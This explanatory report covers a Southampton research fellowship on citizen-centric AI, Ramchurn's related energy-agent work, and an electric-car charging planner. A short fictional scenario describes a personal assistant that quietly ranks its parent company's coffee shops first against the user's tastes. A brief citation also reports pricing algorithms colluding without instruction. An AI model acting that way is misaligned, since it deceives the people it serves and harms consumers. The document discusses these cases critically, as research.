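# The Turing AI Fellowship on citizen-centric AI at Southampton, and Gopal Ramchurn's connection with it

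## Who holds the fellowship, and how Gopal Ramchurn is connected with it

Sebastian Stein, a professor at the University of Southampton, holds the Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship "Citizen-Centric AI Systems" (CCAIS), a five-year UK research award worth £1.4 million. The government announced it in November 2020. Stein and his team study software that makes or supports decisions about services such as electricity, car charging and transport, and look for ways to make it serve the people affected by those decisions. They call these people citizens, meaning anyone who uses an AI system or is directly affected by one, regardless of nationality or expertise. Stein's research group is also called CCAIS.

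Sarvapali Ramchurn, known as Gopal, is a professor of artificial intelligence at the same university. He works on closely related problems and leads larger programmes, but he does not hold the fellowship. Stein is the only Southampton entry in *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the government's list of award holders, updated in February 2025. Ramchurn is also absent from the team list on the CCAIS website in November 2026, which gives Stein as principal investigator (the researcher responsible for the grant) and Enrico Gerding, Stephanie Gauthier, Jennifer Williams and Vahid Yazdanpanah as academic collaborators.

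Some of the confusion may come from a similar title. Ramchurn has been a Turing Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The University of Southampton's *Southampton academics named as Fellows of The Alan Turing Institute* (2018) lists him, and its *Thirty colleagues appointed as Turing Fellows for 2021-22 academic year* (2021) lists both him and Stein. Turing Fellows joined the Institute's network of universities and partners, and the 2021 appointments were for twelve months. These fellowships are separate from the Turing AI Fellowships, although the Institute also ran the first round of those.

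### Agents, preferences and a household example

In this field, an agent is a program, robot or person that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to achieve an aim. A personal agent is software that holds one person's data, learns their preferences and deals with service providers on their behalf. To compare options, it needs a utility function, a formula that scores each option by how much the person wants it, usually by weighting features such as time and cost.

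Suppose a woman plugs in her electric car at six in the evening. Her personal agent can start charging at once, which costs £4 and finishes at ten, or wait for cheap night electricity, which costs £1.50 and finishes at four in the morning. A very simple utility function for this choice (the numbers are invented) is

U = −c − w × h

where c is the cost in pounds, h is the number of hours until the car is full, and w is the amount she would pay to have it ready an hour sooner. If w is 30p, charging at once scores −5.20 and waiting scores −4.50, so the agent waits. If she is a doctor on call and w is £1, the scores are −8 and −11.50, and the agent starts immediately. The difficulty is that nobody knows their own w. The agent has to work it out by asking questions or observing choices, a task that researchers call preference elicitation.

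If ten such households share a street cable that can charge only four cars at a time, each agent's choice affects the other nine households. The street is then a multiagent system, in which several decision-makers, software or human, act on their own aims and affect one another. If the most urgent cars go first, everybody has a reason to exaggerate their urgency. Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as prices or auctions, under which self-interested people produce a good joint outcome. Here the rule might be a fee for jumping the queue, high enough that a false claim of urgency costs more than it gains.

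When the award began, Stein warned in the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* that large AI systems may need private information, such as health data, and may also "encourage people to misrepresent their requirements for personal benefit". To protect privacy, his plan is for personal agents to store what they learn on private devices and use it only in their owners' interests, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence re-imagined to tackle society's challenges with people at its heart* (2020). His slides for an industry conference, *Citizen-Centric AI Systems* (2022), put the agent between the citizen, with her data, and providers of energy, mobility and public services. On the imaginary street, the network operator would learn that a car must be fully charged by seven, but not about the hospital appointment at eight.

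The third strand of the research concerns explanation and fairness. The University of Southampton's official project description, *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems*, promises a feedback loop in which citizens and other stakeholders can audit decisions and change how the system behaves. It argues that most existing work on explainable and fair AI deals with single decisions, whereas the group wants to handle long sequences of them. This matters because a household may well have a grievance if it waits every night, though not if it waits only one, and no single night's record would reveal it.

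These aims are in some tension, because the less information leaves each home, the harder it is for outsiders to check that the queue was fair or that the claims of urgency were true. A system that provides privacy, honesty and auditability together therefore needs more than a separate technique for each.

### The terms of the award

The Turing AI Fellowships began as a £46 million scheme, with three kinds of award, to attract, keep and develop AI researchers in the UK. The Alan Turing Institute delivered an initial group of fellowships in 2019. Fifteen Acceleration Fellowships followed in November 2020, for mid-career researchers whom the funders thought capable of becoming world leaders within five years. The World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, for people already at that level, went to five researchers in 2021, two in 2023 and three in 2024. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national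 research funder, has since added the Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships, which offered £22 million to established researchers in 2025, and the Turing AI Global Fellowships, which pay for researchers based abroad to move to Britain.

The fifteen Acceleration Fellows shared £20 million, so Stein's £1.4 million was close to the average. His undated *CV*, apparently from early in the award, lists the sum as £1.16 million. Neither he nor the university explains the difference, but the two figures may well describe the same grant, since UK research councils normally pay 80 per cent of a project's full cost and £1.16 million is 80 per cent of £1.45 million.

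The university named nine partners at the outset and gave most of them a specific role. EA Technology, an electricity-network company, and Energy Systems Catapult, a publicly backed UK innovation centre, were to help design charging schemes for electric cars that take drivers' incentives into account. Siemens Mobility, Thales and Connected Places Catapult would work on on-demand transport. Fawley Waterside, a planned new town near Southampton, offered a local setting for the energy and transport work. The team planned to work with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, on disaster-response tools that draw on reports from the public, and with Dstl and Thales on studies in national security and policing. UTU Technologies would study how people can share recommendations with trusted peers without losing control of their data, and IBM Research would help build tools for explanation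 and fairness. CCAIS's *Our partners* also lists Jaguar Land Rover.

National security and policing are an odd fit for a programme about citizens' control over their own data. A person under police inquiry cannot opt out the way a driver can switch to another charging app, and it is not obvious whose interests a personal agent would serve in that situation.

The award probably ended at the end of 2025. Stein's CV dates it to 2021–25, though a CV written near the start can only give planned dates. Two fellowships from the same round ran from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *8032 EPSRC Turing AI Fellowship* and UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship*, the funder's record of an award now at King's College London. However, the University of Southampton's description of Stein's project gives no end date, and UKRI could have granted an extension. In November 2026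 CCAIS still described itself as a group with five-year fellowship funding, and the university lists several 2026 publications under the project. Neither fact proves that the award was still running, since papers often appear after a grant ends and websites are slow to change.

### Ramchurn's work and the programmes he leads

In Connected Places Catapult's *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ramchurn traces his interest in disasters to his childhood in Mauritius, where news of an approaching cyclone did not always reach people in time. After a degree at Imperial College London, he went to Southampton for a doctorate because its researchers were leaders in agent-based computing. He later worked on RoboCup Rescue, which simulates fires and blocked roads in a city so that researchers can test how best to route the emergency services. Stein led a team that came second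 in the RoboCup Rescue simulation contest in 2010. Ramchurn has also designed ride-sharing algorithms, including some that match passengers likely to be comfortable travelling with strangers. RAi UK's *Professor Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn FIET* lists energy systems and disaster management as his specialist fields, and he is co-chief executive of Empati, a green hydrogen start-up.

In the Catapult interview, Ramchurn called himself an "AI optimist" who expects the technology to cut costs and make infrastructure more resilient. He worries about who controls it. Over the past decade, he said, AI has given some companies the power "to exploit, rather than serve, society", and a rush to make money from it would serve the richest people first. He also mentioned lost jobs and new cyber-security risks. He was more hopeful about trust. Passengers grew comfortable with the driverless trains of London's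 Docklands Light Railway over time, and he expects autonomous cars to follow a similar path, though slowly. The comparison suits vehicles better than personal agents. A crash is obvious, but a household might never notice that its agent had picked a worse tariff, so years of uneventful use would be weaker evidence that the agent deserved its trust.

The first of his two national programmes is the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, or TAS Hub, which brought together the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London. UKRI had chosen Southampton as its host by November 2020, the month of Stein's award. According to the University of Southampton, the Hub was at the centre of a £33 million programme and coordinated six research nodes elsewhere, aiming for autonomous systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Schneiders, one of the Hub's researchers,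 gives its own grant as £14.07 million on the web page *Selected projects*. The AI Standards Hub's *Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn* refers to his directorship of the TAS Hub in the past tense.

He then became chief executive of Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a £31 million national programme that started in 2023. According to the University of Southampton, the programme spends its money on building a network of researchers, companies and policymakers; research and innovation projects; training; and work with the public and government. RAi UK (2023) opened a £10 million competition for "keystone" projects of £2 million to £3.5 million each, more per project than the whole of Stein's fellowship. Work was to start in May 2024. One of these projects, PROBabLE Futures, studies probabilistic AI in law enforcement. RAi UK (2025) reported in its annual review that the researchers it supports had recorded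 157 publications and 36 cases of influence on policy by August 2025, which doesn't show how much any policy changed.

RAi UK has continued past the planned term of Stein's award. In its June newsletter, RAi UK (2026) linked to a call for "Responsible Compute Awards", and in the same month the University of Southampton's *Research Fellow in Responsible AI Translation* (2026) advertised a post in the programme with funding until 31 March 2028. Ramchurn was also a senior adviser, with a focus on sustainability, to the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chaired.

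### Where the fellowship and the programmes meet

Stein and Ramchurn belong to the same department and have worked in the same research group, Agents, Interaction and Complexity. Their projects also share staff. CCAIS describes Sarah Kiden as a research fellow in both CCAIS and RAi UK, and Eike Schneiders, a researcher on the TAS Hub, co-wrote a 2025 CCAIS group paper. *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team* names Stein's fellowship as the team's source of funding and says that the team "collaborates closely" with RAi UK.

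The fellowship shares some publications with Ramchurn's programmes, the TAS Hub and RAi UK. The 2025 group paper, by Stein, Kiden and nineteen others, is listed under all three. Ramchurn did not co-write it, so its listing under his programmes is no evidence that he took part in the research. Co-authorship is better evidence, and he wrote a 2026 conference paper with Jayati Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and Stein that the University of Southampton lists under the fellowship. It is also among RAi UK's outputs. Stein and Ramchurn co-wrote a 2024 report listed by RAi UK with twenty-three others, and both put their names to joint evidence to Parliament in 2025.

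The university names Stein alone as lead researcher on the fellowship, and neither its project description nor the CCAIS team list includes Ramchurn as a co-investigator, supervisor or adviser. He is documented as a close colleague and co-author who runs related programmes. Co-authoring a few of the fellowship's outputs does not make him an investigator on it, and listing a paper under more than one grant does not show how much each grant paid towards it. The connection goes back further than the joint work with RAi UK, since Ramchurn was building software agents for home energy before the fellowship existed, and he and Stein wrote a paper together in 2021.

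## From household energy agents to the citizen-centric design, 2011 to 2024

Ramchurn's earlier research on household electricity began with the surges in demand that can occur when many homes wait for cheap power. Suppose 100 homes each have a 2 kW washing machine that runs for an hour, and an agent in each home waits for the cheapest hour of the night. All the machines start together and draw 200 kW. If the washes are spread evenly over four hours, only 25 machines run at once, drawing 50 kW. In the first case, every agent gets its owner the lowest price, but the network may be worse off than it would be without automation.

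Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues (2011), in *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, looked for a way to flatten such peaks without a central controller. They first simulated 500 homes under three pricing schemes. With a fixed price, demand stayed high through the morning and evening. A two-rate tariff moved the peak into the cheap period. Prices that changed every half-hour produced new peaks because all the agents reacted to the same low price. One computer could in principle schedule every home, but a standard solver ran out of memory beyond 75 homes, and households might not want a controller to override their choices.

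### A simulation of 5,000 homes

In the model, an agent decides when to run the washing machine and dryer by weighing the price of electricity against the inconvenience of waiting. Suppose, using invented prices, that electricity costs 30p per kilowatt-hour at six o'clock and 10p at ten. A 2 kW machine that runs for an hour then costs 40p less to run at ten. If the household puts the inconvenience at 8p an hour, the four-hour wait counts as 32p, so the agent waits. At 12p an hour, it counts as 48p, so the agent runs the wash at six. The agent also plans the heating, using the rate at which the house loses heat, so that the rooms are warm when people are in.

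The new idea was to make the agents slow to change their habits. Each day an agent updates the delay for a machine by the rule

d(new) = d(old) + β × (d(best) − d(old))

where d(best) is the ideal delay at the prices it predicts for the next day, and β, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how fast it moves. If the ideal delay is four hours and β is 0.25, an agent that has never delayed the wash moves it by one hour on the first day and by an hour and three-quarters on the second. Other homes are moving too, so the cheap hour becomes less cheap and the ideal delay shrinks. For heating, each agent redraws its plan on any given day with a probability α, which the researchers set at 5 per cent. The agents never communicate with one another and coordinate only through the price.

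In simulations of 5,000 homes, peak household demand fell by up to 17 per cent and carbon emissions by up to 6 per cent. Household demand in Britain then peaked at more than 15 GW, so a 17 per cent cut would equal about 2.5 GW of generating capacity. The load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, rose from 0.6 to nearly 0.76, which the researchers estimated was the best possible result. When every home revised its plan every day, the load factor averaged 0.55, below the initial 0.6.

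These figures are based on average winter demand and assume that the agents know exactly how much each delay bothers their owners. Ramchurn and colleagues left for future work how the grid would be affected if only some buildings had an agent. Assuming that people care only about money, they did calculate that homes with an agent would save more than homes without one at every level of adoption, and they predicted that everyone would eventually get one.

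Ramchurn also worked on home batteries. In *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid*, Voice et al. (2011) proved that a supplier's pricing scheme and a population of selfish battery agents would settle into an efficient pattern. In their simulations, based on UK grid data, homes with an average of 10 kWh of storage saved up to 16 per cent on energy costs.

### Agents in real homes

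Ramchurn and his colleagues then moved from simulations to studies with people. *Doing the laundry with agents* (Costanza, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that gave ten households a system for booking washing-machine slots. The bookings let an agent charge a battery beforehand, while electricity was cheap. *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that gave ten people in Southampton an agent to help them choose their tariff for the next day.

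Participants paid for their real electricity use at imaginary tariffs from a £30 budget, and kept whatever remained. A fixed tariff cost 15p a unit. The riskiest alternative cost 3p a unit while the wind supply lasted and 23p after that. A home using ten units would pay £1.50 on the fixed tariff. On the wind tariff it would pay £1.10 if the wind covered six units, but £1.70 if it covered only three.

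Participants could have the agent text them a suggestion, switch tariffs and tell them afterwards, or switch without telling them. Over 14 days, nobody chose to have it switch without telling them. Five people tried automatic switching with a text message, and two of them later went back to suggestions. The other five kept the default setting, which was suggestions, though some may not have made a deliberate choice. Ten volunteers recruited through personal contacts are also weak evidence about the public. The interviews are more informative. People mostly trusted the agent, even though it sometimes chose badly, but they liked to check what it was doing. One woman told it she would be away for the weekend, which improved its forecast without her having to make the decision herself.

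A later trial exposed a problem with thermostats that learn users' preferences. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) fitted 30 UK households with smart thermostats for four weeks, with energy prices that changed every half-hour. Two of the three designs learned what temperature a household wanted at each price. All the participants interviewed were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf. But the algorithm considered only the price and the chosen temperature, whereas people also adjusted the heating to suit the weather, or because they were cooking or nobody was home. One participant came in to find the house far too warm, and another wanted it cooler at night, whatever the price. Some users of the learning designs wrongly thought that the thermostat was learning their daily routine.

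### The 2021 paper with Stein

By 2021 Ramchurn was writing about a much wider class of systems. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings (2021) argue that AI will increasingly work alongside people, and that making each program reliable will not be enough because new failures can arise when people and programs work together. For example, if a CCTV operator who tends to flag people of a certain age or skin colour teaches a system to recognise intruders, the system learns the same prejudice. Its advice then strengthens the operator's belief. They call for records that trace each decision to its source, simulations of whole teams of people and machines, and explanations that let users ask what would happen if circumstances changed.

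They also set out most of what became the citizen-centric design. They propose "a citizen-centric approach", based on personal agents, to learn people's preferences without collecting their data centrally. They cite the household tariff experiments in support, which makes this passage the clearest link between Ramchurn's energy research and the fellowship. They also suggest in this passage using third parties to pool anonymised data, and incentives to discourage people from lying.

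According to the paper's note on contributions, Ramchurn wrote the part that contains the idea, while Stein wrote two fictional scenarios and contributed to the rest. But Stein's plan for the fellowship already included personal agents in 2020, so the idea can't simply be credited to Ramchurn. The acknowledgements list the AXA Research Fund, a UK research-council grant on smart cities and the TAS Hub as funders, and say that the Turing fellowship also supported Stein. The University of Southampton lists the paper under another project that Ramchurn leads.

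One of Stein's scenarios shows how a personal agent may know its user's tastes very well and still work partly for the company behind it. Sarah's digital assistant, Alice, arranges a meeting with George's assistant, Bob. The company behind Alice also owns coffee shops, so Alice puts them at the top of the list. Bob accepts the first suggestion, not knowing that George dislikes the chain.

### The 2023 design

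*Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2023) turned these ideas into a general design. The paper is a research agenda, published in a conference track for speculative ideas, and describes no experiment. It draws on a workshop the two held in September 2022 with people from 15 organisations, including companies, universities and government agencies. The participants discussed uses in transport, home energy, voice services and recommendations from trusted friends. They also asked for explanations aimed at users as well as programmers, and for systems that can recover from unforeseen failures. Stein and Yazdanpanah say they presented the design separately to members of the public, but do not report what those people thought of it. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) draws on the group's later design work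 with the public.

The design can be followed through a single journey to work:

1. A woman's travel and health records stay on her own device, or with a third party she trusts.
2. Her personal agent reads them and learns that she will pay a little more to avoid changing buses.
3. When she needs a taxi, the agent gives the company the pick-up point and time but not the medical reason for the trip. Providers run their own algorithms and receive at most the data that a transaction requires, within the limits she has set.
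4. A "preference aggregator", an outside body that pools anonymised data under published rules, helps agents that know little about their owners.
5. She and others affected can find out how the system reached its decisions, and can ask for changes.

The fourth step deals with the cold-start problem. A new car-charging agent might start with the pooled average of what owners would pay to have the car ready an hour sooner, say 40p, and revise the figure after observing its own owner for a few weeks. This would work well for a typical driver, but the doctor on call would pay £1, so at first her agent might leave the car uncharged on a night when she needed it.

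### Learning what people want, and keeping them honest

Stein and Yazdanpanah set four requirements for such a system, which Stein had also listed in his 2022 slides. It must be citizen-aware, meaning that it knows what people need and prefer while respecting their privacy. To learn these preferences, they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, and discrete choice models, which estimate how much weight people give to features such as price and time when choosing between options. An agent can also ask its owner directly. Ramchurn and colleagues had proposed that it do so only when the expected benefit exceeds the bother, so it should not ask a question likely to save 10p if the owner would value the bother of answering at 30p. Agents could share what they learn using federated learning, which trains a common model without moving the raw data,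 and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution.

An agent has to learn enough from a few observations without pestering people. The thermostat trial suggests this is hard because an algorithm can have plenty of data on one cause of behaviour and miss the others. The fellowship later tried to solve the same problem in its planner for charging stops on long car journeys.

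A citizen-beneficial system acts in people's interests and encourages behaviour that helps society. Stein and Yazdanpanah would combine preferences using social choice theory, the study of how groups make joint decisions, so that the majority does not simply get its way. They would also use subsidies, taxes and rewards such as public recognition. People may lie about their preferences if they gain by it, which mechanism design is meant to discourage.

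Two drivers, Asha and Ben, want the same charging slot, which is worth £6 to her and £4 to him. If the slot is free and goes to whoever claims to need it more, both gain by exaggerating. Ben may say £10 and Asha £20, and the claims soon carry no information. If instead the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid, neither can do better than bid honestly. When both do, Asha wins, pays £4 and is £2 better off. Bidding more would not change her price, and bidding below £4 would lose her the slot. Ben could win only by bidding more than £6, and he would then pay £6 for a slot worth £4 to him.

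The auction gives the slot to the person who will pay more for it, who is not always the person who needs it more. Ben might be a care worker with an urgent shift and little money, while Asha might want to avoid a short wait.

### Fairness and the right to check

The design must therefore also be citizen-sensitive, meaning that its decisions are fair and inclusive. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose numerical measures of fairness, agreed separately for each field with the help of lawyers and social scientists. They think people may expect fixed prices for health care but accept taxi fares that rise with demand, which seems plausible, though they offer no survey to support it. People may also disagree within one field. Ben could argue for giving the slot to the more urgent case and Asha for taking turns, so one measure may not satisfy both.

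Finally, the system should be citizen-auditable, so that people without technical training can understand its decisions and help to correct them. Stein and Yazdanpanah want explanations to cover the system's purpose, not only the inputs that affected one result, and users to be able to adjust its behaviour to their own ethical views within the law. The open problem is how to explain a decision that depends on other people's private data. If Ben asks why he lost the slot, a full answer would reveal Asha's bid, and a vague one would give him little reason to believe it.

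### When preferences and conditions change

In the charging auction, both drivers know what the slot is worth to them and bid only once. Koohy, Buermann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI*, consider what happens when neither is true. The slot Asha values at £6 may be worth £9 to her if a meeting moves. A windless evening may cut the supply of cheap power, and bad weather may change how many people want to drive. The paper argues that incentives should keep adjusting as conditions and preferences change, and should include more than money. The team included a researcher from Zaptec, which makes car chargers. Like the 2023 paper, this one sets out an agenda and does not report a trial.

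Adjusting the incentives can undo the honesty that the auction achieved. Suppose the operator learns from past bids and sets next week's minimum price 10p below this week's winning bid. If Asha honestly bids £6, she pays £4 now but at least £5.90 next time. If she bids £4.50, she still wins and pays £4, and next week's minimum is only £4.40. She therefore has a reason to understate what the slot is worth, although the auction has not changed. Stein listed the interaction between learning and strategic behaviour as an open question in 2022. An operator could avoid the problem by promising not to use old bids, but would then lose much of the information it needs to adapt.

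Koohy and colleagues also criticise their own field. They argue that a rule that rewards honesty is of little use if people do not understand it and try to beat it anyway, and they cite experimental evidence of this from the scheme that matches American medical graduates with hospital posts. Researchers have developed rules that make it easier to see that honesty is the best strategy, but these can lead to worse allocations. Koohy and colleagues complain that even these rules are based more on mathematical neatness than on what real users find convincing. They want simpler rules, judged by how they perform on ordinary days as well as in the worst case.

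Letting learning software set prices carries its own risks. Koohy and colleagues cite research in which competing sellers' pricing algorithms colluded without communicating and without anyone intending it. A badly designed system could also raise taxi fares sharply during a flood or storm, when people most need to travel. In both cases the software might be scoring well on the measure it was given, which is a good reason to let someone outside the company see how it sets prices.

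### Conflicts between the aims

Fairness, privacy and personal benefit can clash even if every part of the design works. Among the ten households on the shared street cable, a fair queue might favour people with medical needs, but only if they disclose them. Stein and Yazdanpanah would let an agent reveal information when this helps its owner. If other households' agents do this, the operator can guess that a household that declares no pressing reason has none, and put it at the back of the queue. A person who keeps a hospital appointment secret would then wait longer.

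Personal benefit conflicts with fairness more directly. An agent that acts for its owner will try to get her car charged tonight, even if she has jumped the queue all week. The operator can limit this with rules or prices, but the agent will still look for the best result for her within them. Koohy and colleagues acknowledge several such tensions. For example, letting users choose their own incentives can make a service harder to run at a profit, and holding resources in reserve makes it more resilient but less efficient. Keeping one of the street's four charging places free for emergencies would leave a quarter of its capacity unused on most nights.

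Neither paper settles who should make these choices. In the 2023 design, public authorities decide what is legal and users set their own preferences within those limits. That works for the temperature of one person's living room but not for a queue, where moving Asha forward moves somebody else back. Stein and Yazdanpanah say that the parties should define fairness together, but give no procedure for resolving disagreements. They also don't say who would supply the personal agents, so the design allows a company like Alice's to do it.

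Koohy and colleagues mention liquid democracy as one possible procedure, in which people can vote on each question themselves or give their vote to someone they trust. This would at least let the households on the street change the rules. But six of the ten could still vote to put the only night-shift worker last, and she would need someone outside the street to appeal to.

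## Learning what electric-car drivers want, 2022 to 2026

Stein's team used long car journeys as a practical test of the citizen-aware requirement, that an agent should learn what its owner wants without pestering her. They began by surveying 1,278 electric-car drivers who had charged on long journeys, according to the University of Southampton's *New app to assist drivers of electric vehicles* (2022). The survey ran from 19 April to 5 May 2022, and over a third of the drivers were unhappy with the experience. Stein (2023) explains in *Sebastian Stein's New Things Fund Blog* that a university fund for projects with potential policy impact paid for the survey.

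The team surveyed drivers online, and in person at rapid-charging sites such as Cobham, Fleet and Winchester and at an electric-vehicle show in Farnborough. It asked them to choose up to ten of 17 reasons for using a charging station and rank them. The reasons ranged from speed and price to good lighting, baby-changing facilities and a nearby playground. Some drivers put time first, while others cared more about cost or a particular facility. *Personalised electric vehicle charging stop planning through online estimators* (Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu, 2024) includes an example set of answers in which the driver most wants a usually quiet station, followed by low cost, speed and baby-changing facilities.

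People at a charging station or an electric-vehicle show are not a random sample of drivers, but other surveys also found widespread dissatisfaction. *EV charging challenges* (2025), a report on motorways and major A-roads, found that 26 per cent of drivers were dissatisfied with charging. The samples and questions differ, so the lower figure does not show that charging had improved. Drivers also vary in how long they will wait. Huseyin (2025), in *Two-thirds of EV drivers willing to make detours for charging*, reports government research in which just over half would queue for up to 15 minutes at a service area before they considered the experience poor. A planner that treats a 15-minute wait as equally bad for everyone will be wrong about many drivers.

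### How the agent learns

Shafipour and her colleagues designed a personal agent that starts with no information about its driver and learns from the routes she chooses. It scores each route with the utility function

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x measures a feature of the route, such as its total charging cost, and each w is a weight between −1 and 1 that shows how much the driver cares about that feature.

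Suppose there are only two features, time and cost, both rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Route A is fast and expensive, with a time of 0.2 and a cost of 0.8. Route B is slow and cheap, with a time of 0.7 and a cost of 0.3. A driver in a hurry might put a weight of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on cost. Her scores are then

- A: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
- B: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

She wants less time and cost, so she takes A, which has the lower score. (With negative weights, she would choose the highest utility, which would still be A.) If she reverses the weights, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.38, so she takes B.

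The agent has to work backwards from the choice to the weights, which it does as follows:

1. It creates 100 guesses, each a complete set of random weights.
2. The driver enters a start and a destination. The agent builds ten possible routes by finding the shortest path, picking at random a station near it that the car can reach, and repeating this from each stop until the car arrives.
3. It scores the ten routes using its current estimate of her weights. It then shows her the best one and a few of the others, chosen at random. In the tests it probably offered three routes in all.
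4. She picks one.
5. The agent checks each guess against every choice she has made so far and counts how many it would have predicted. It drops guesses that keep failing.
6. It brings the set back up to 100. A fifth of the new guesses are random. The others combine weights from guesses that succeeded, and the agent is more likely to reuse a value that has succeeded often. It rejects any new guess that would have predicted none of her past choices.

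For its current estimate, the agent averages the guesses and gives more influence to those with more successes:

W = Σ(s × w) / Σs

where w is the set of weights in one guess and s is the number of choices it predicted. If a guess of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on cost has three successes, and a guess of 0.4 and 0.6 has one, the average is 0.7 on time and 0.3 on cost.

Shafipour had worked on a related problem before. *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution* (Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to estimate how unfamiliar teammates make decisions, so that an agent can work with them without rules agreed in advance.

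The driver only has to pick a route, which is easier than putting a price on an hour of her time. But if the two weights add up to 1, choosing A over B shows only that her weight on time is above 0.5. To tell 0.6 from 0.8, the agent needs a pair of routes for which those two weights lead to different choices. For example, if one route has a time of 0.3 and a cost of 0.9, and another has a time of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2, a driver with a weight of 0.8 on time takes the first and a driver with 0.6 takes the second. The agent picks the alternatives at random instead of looking for such pairs. Other researchers have developed ways to choose the most useful question, and adding one might reduce the number of journeys the agent needs.

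Combining weights from different guesses can also go wrong, because only the ratio between the weights in a guess affects the choice. A guess of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on cost predicts the same choices as one of 0.08 and 0.02. If the agent takes the time weight from the second and the cost weight from the first, it gets 0.08 and 0.2, which describes a driver who cares mostly about cost. The check in step 6 removes the combined guess only if it fits none of her earlier choices.

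### Testing the method on simulated journeys

Shafipour and colleagues tested the agent without drivers using it. They converted the rankings of 1,000 survey participants into weights and had a computer choose the route with the highest utility for each person. The weight of a feature was 1 divided by its rank, so a driver's second priority counted half as much as the first. This rule is convenient, but a ranking cannot show how much somebody would pay to save ten minutes.

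The tests covered only speed, cost, food and toilets, so they left out two priorities of the driver in the example above: a quiet station, which she ranked first, and baby-changing facilities, which she ranked fourth. She ranked cost second, speed third, food fifth and toilets seventh, so by the paper's formula their weights should be 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The paper instead gives 1/5 for cost. This may be a misprint, but the same mistake in the code would have affected the results.

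The researchers also invented the roads and stations. They placed 20 stations on a 10-by-10 grid and 80 on a 20-by-20 grid, and created ten scenarios for each grid. Charging speeds ranged from 10 to 300 kW and prices from 1p to 100p per kilowatt-hour. Each car had a maximum range of 30 to 300 miles and started with its battery 50 to 90 per cent full. The team ran the scenarios 20 times for each participant.

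It compared the agent with three established methods: a discrete choice model, a decision tree and a deep Q-network. A decision tree predicts a choice through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a deep Q-network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. On both grids, the agent needed fewer interactions than any of them to bring the average error in the weights down to 0.01. Its error was the lowest from the second interaction onwards, while the other three showed no sign of converging. It also came closer to the best available route after a few interactions.

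The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Choices reveal only the proportions between weights, so a method could get every proportion right and still show a large error because its weights were all twice as big as the true ones. Discrete choice models are especially prone to this error because the size of their weights depends on how consistent a person's choices are. Shafipour and colleagues do not say that they rescaled the weights before comparing them. Their measure of distance from the best route has a similar flaw, because it scores the best route with the driver's true weights but the chosen route with the agent's estimates. It can therefore show a gap even when the routes are the same. A better test would score both with the true weights.

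The simulated drivers were also unusually easy to learn from, because they never made a mistake or changed their minds, and they chose by the same kind of formula that the agent was trying to fit. A real driver might take the expensive route because it is raining or a child needs the toilet. The learning thermostats in Alan and colleagues' trial missed reasons like these. Shafipour and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic, roadworks and distracted drivers could change the results, and they planned large trials on real roads. They also wanted the agent to learn how a driver's preferences depend on who is in the car and whether the driver is in a hurry. The tests show that the method can recover simple, stable preferences from a small number of choices, but they do not yet show that it would suit real drivers.

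### The EVtonomy app

The team also built an app. The version that Augustin, Shafipour and Stein presented at a conference in May 2024 asked drivers to state their preferences on a settings page, and it weighed only time and cost. Their paper, *EVtonomy* (2024), describes no learning from later choices and no tests with users. Earlier descriptions for the public gave the impression that the app already learned from its users. The University of Southampton said in 2022 that an algorithm "learns drivers' preferences", and CCAIS's *EVtonomy* (2023) said the same, adding that the app took account of facilities.

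The app was also more realistic than the simulation, using a public register of 25,801 real charging stations and a European database of car models. A driver entered her car, its current charge and her destination. The app then searched for a route by adding the time and cost of reaching each station to an estimate for the rest of the trip that assumed the cheapest and fastest charging available. It showed the recommended stops on a map with their charging speeds and prices. According to Augustin and colleagues, rivals such as Zapmap, A Better Route Planner and Google Maps did not account for how much a driver wanted to spend on charging.

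A settings page works from the first journey and lets the driver see and correct what the app assumes about her. However, she has to know how much she cares about time compared with cost, which the learning method was meant to make unnecessary. The app could have combined settings with learning by using her stated preferences as the first guess and adjusting them as she chose routes. The app also required an account with a username, email address and password, and the team could run it on a public server. This departs from the citizen-centric design, in which a personal agent keeps information about its owner on the owner's device.

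Shafipour and Stein founded a company, also called EVtonomy, to develop the app. In 2023 they won support from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, to meet customers and partners in Germany, and joined the university's start-up programme, which took them to San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The app had still not launched when Stein gave an interview for UKTN's *Evtonomy founder*. According to the article, the app could show when a station was out of service and estimate waiting times. The 2024 paper lists charger status and waiting times among possible future features.

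The company's fate is unclear. UKRI's *Future Electric Vehicle Energy Networks supporting Renewables (FEVER)* records a £74,193 grant from August 2023 to September 2024 for the "Development and User Validation" of an AI-based routing prototype, but gives no results. *EVtonomy*, CCAIS's page on the project, doesn't mention a launch or a field trial. Drivers may have tested the prototype without the team publishing their feedback.

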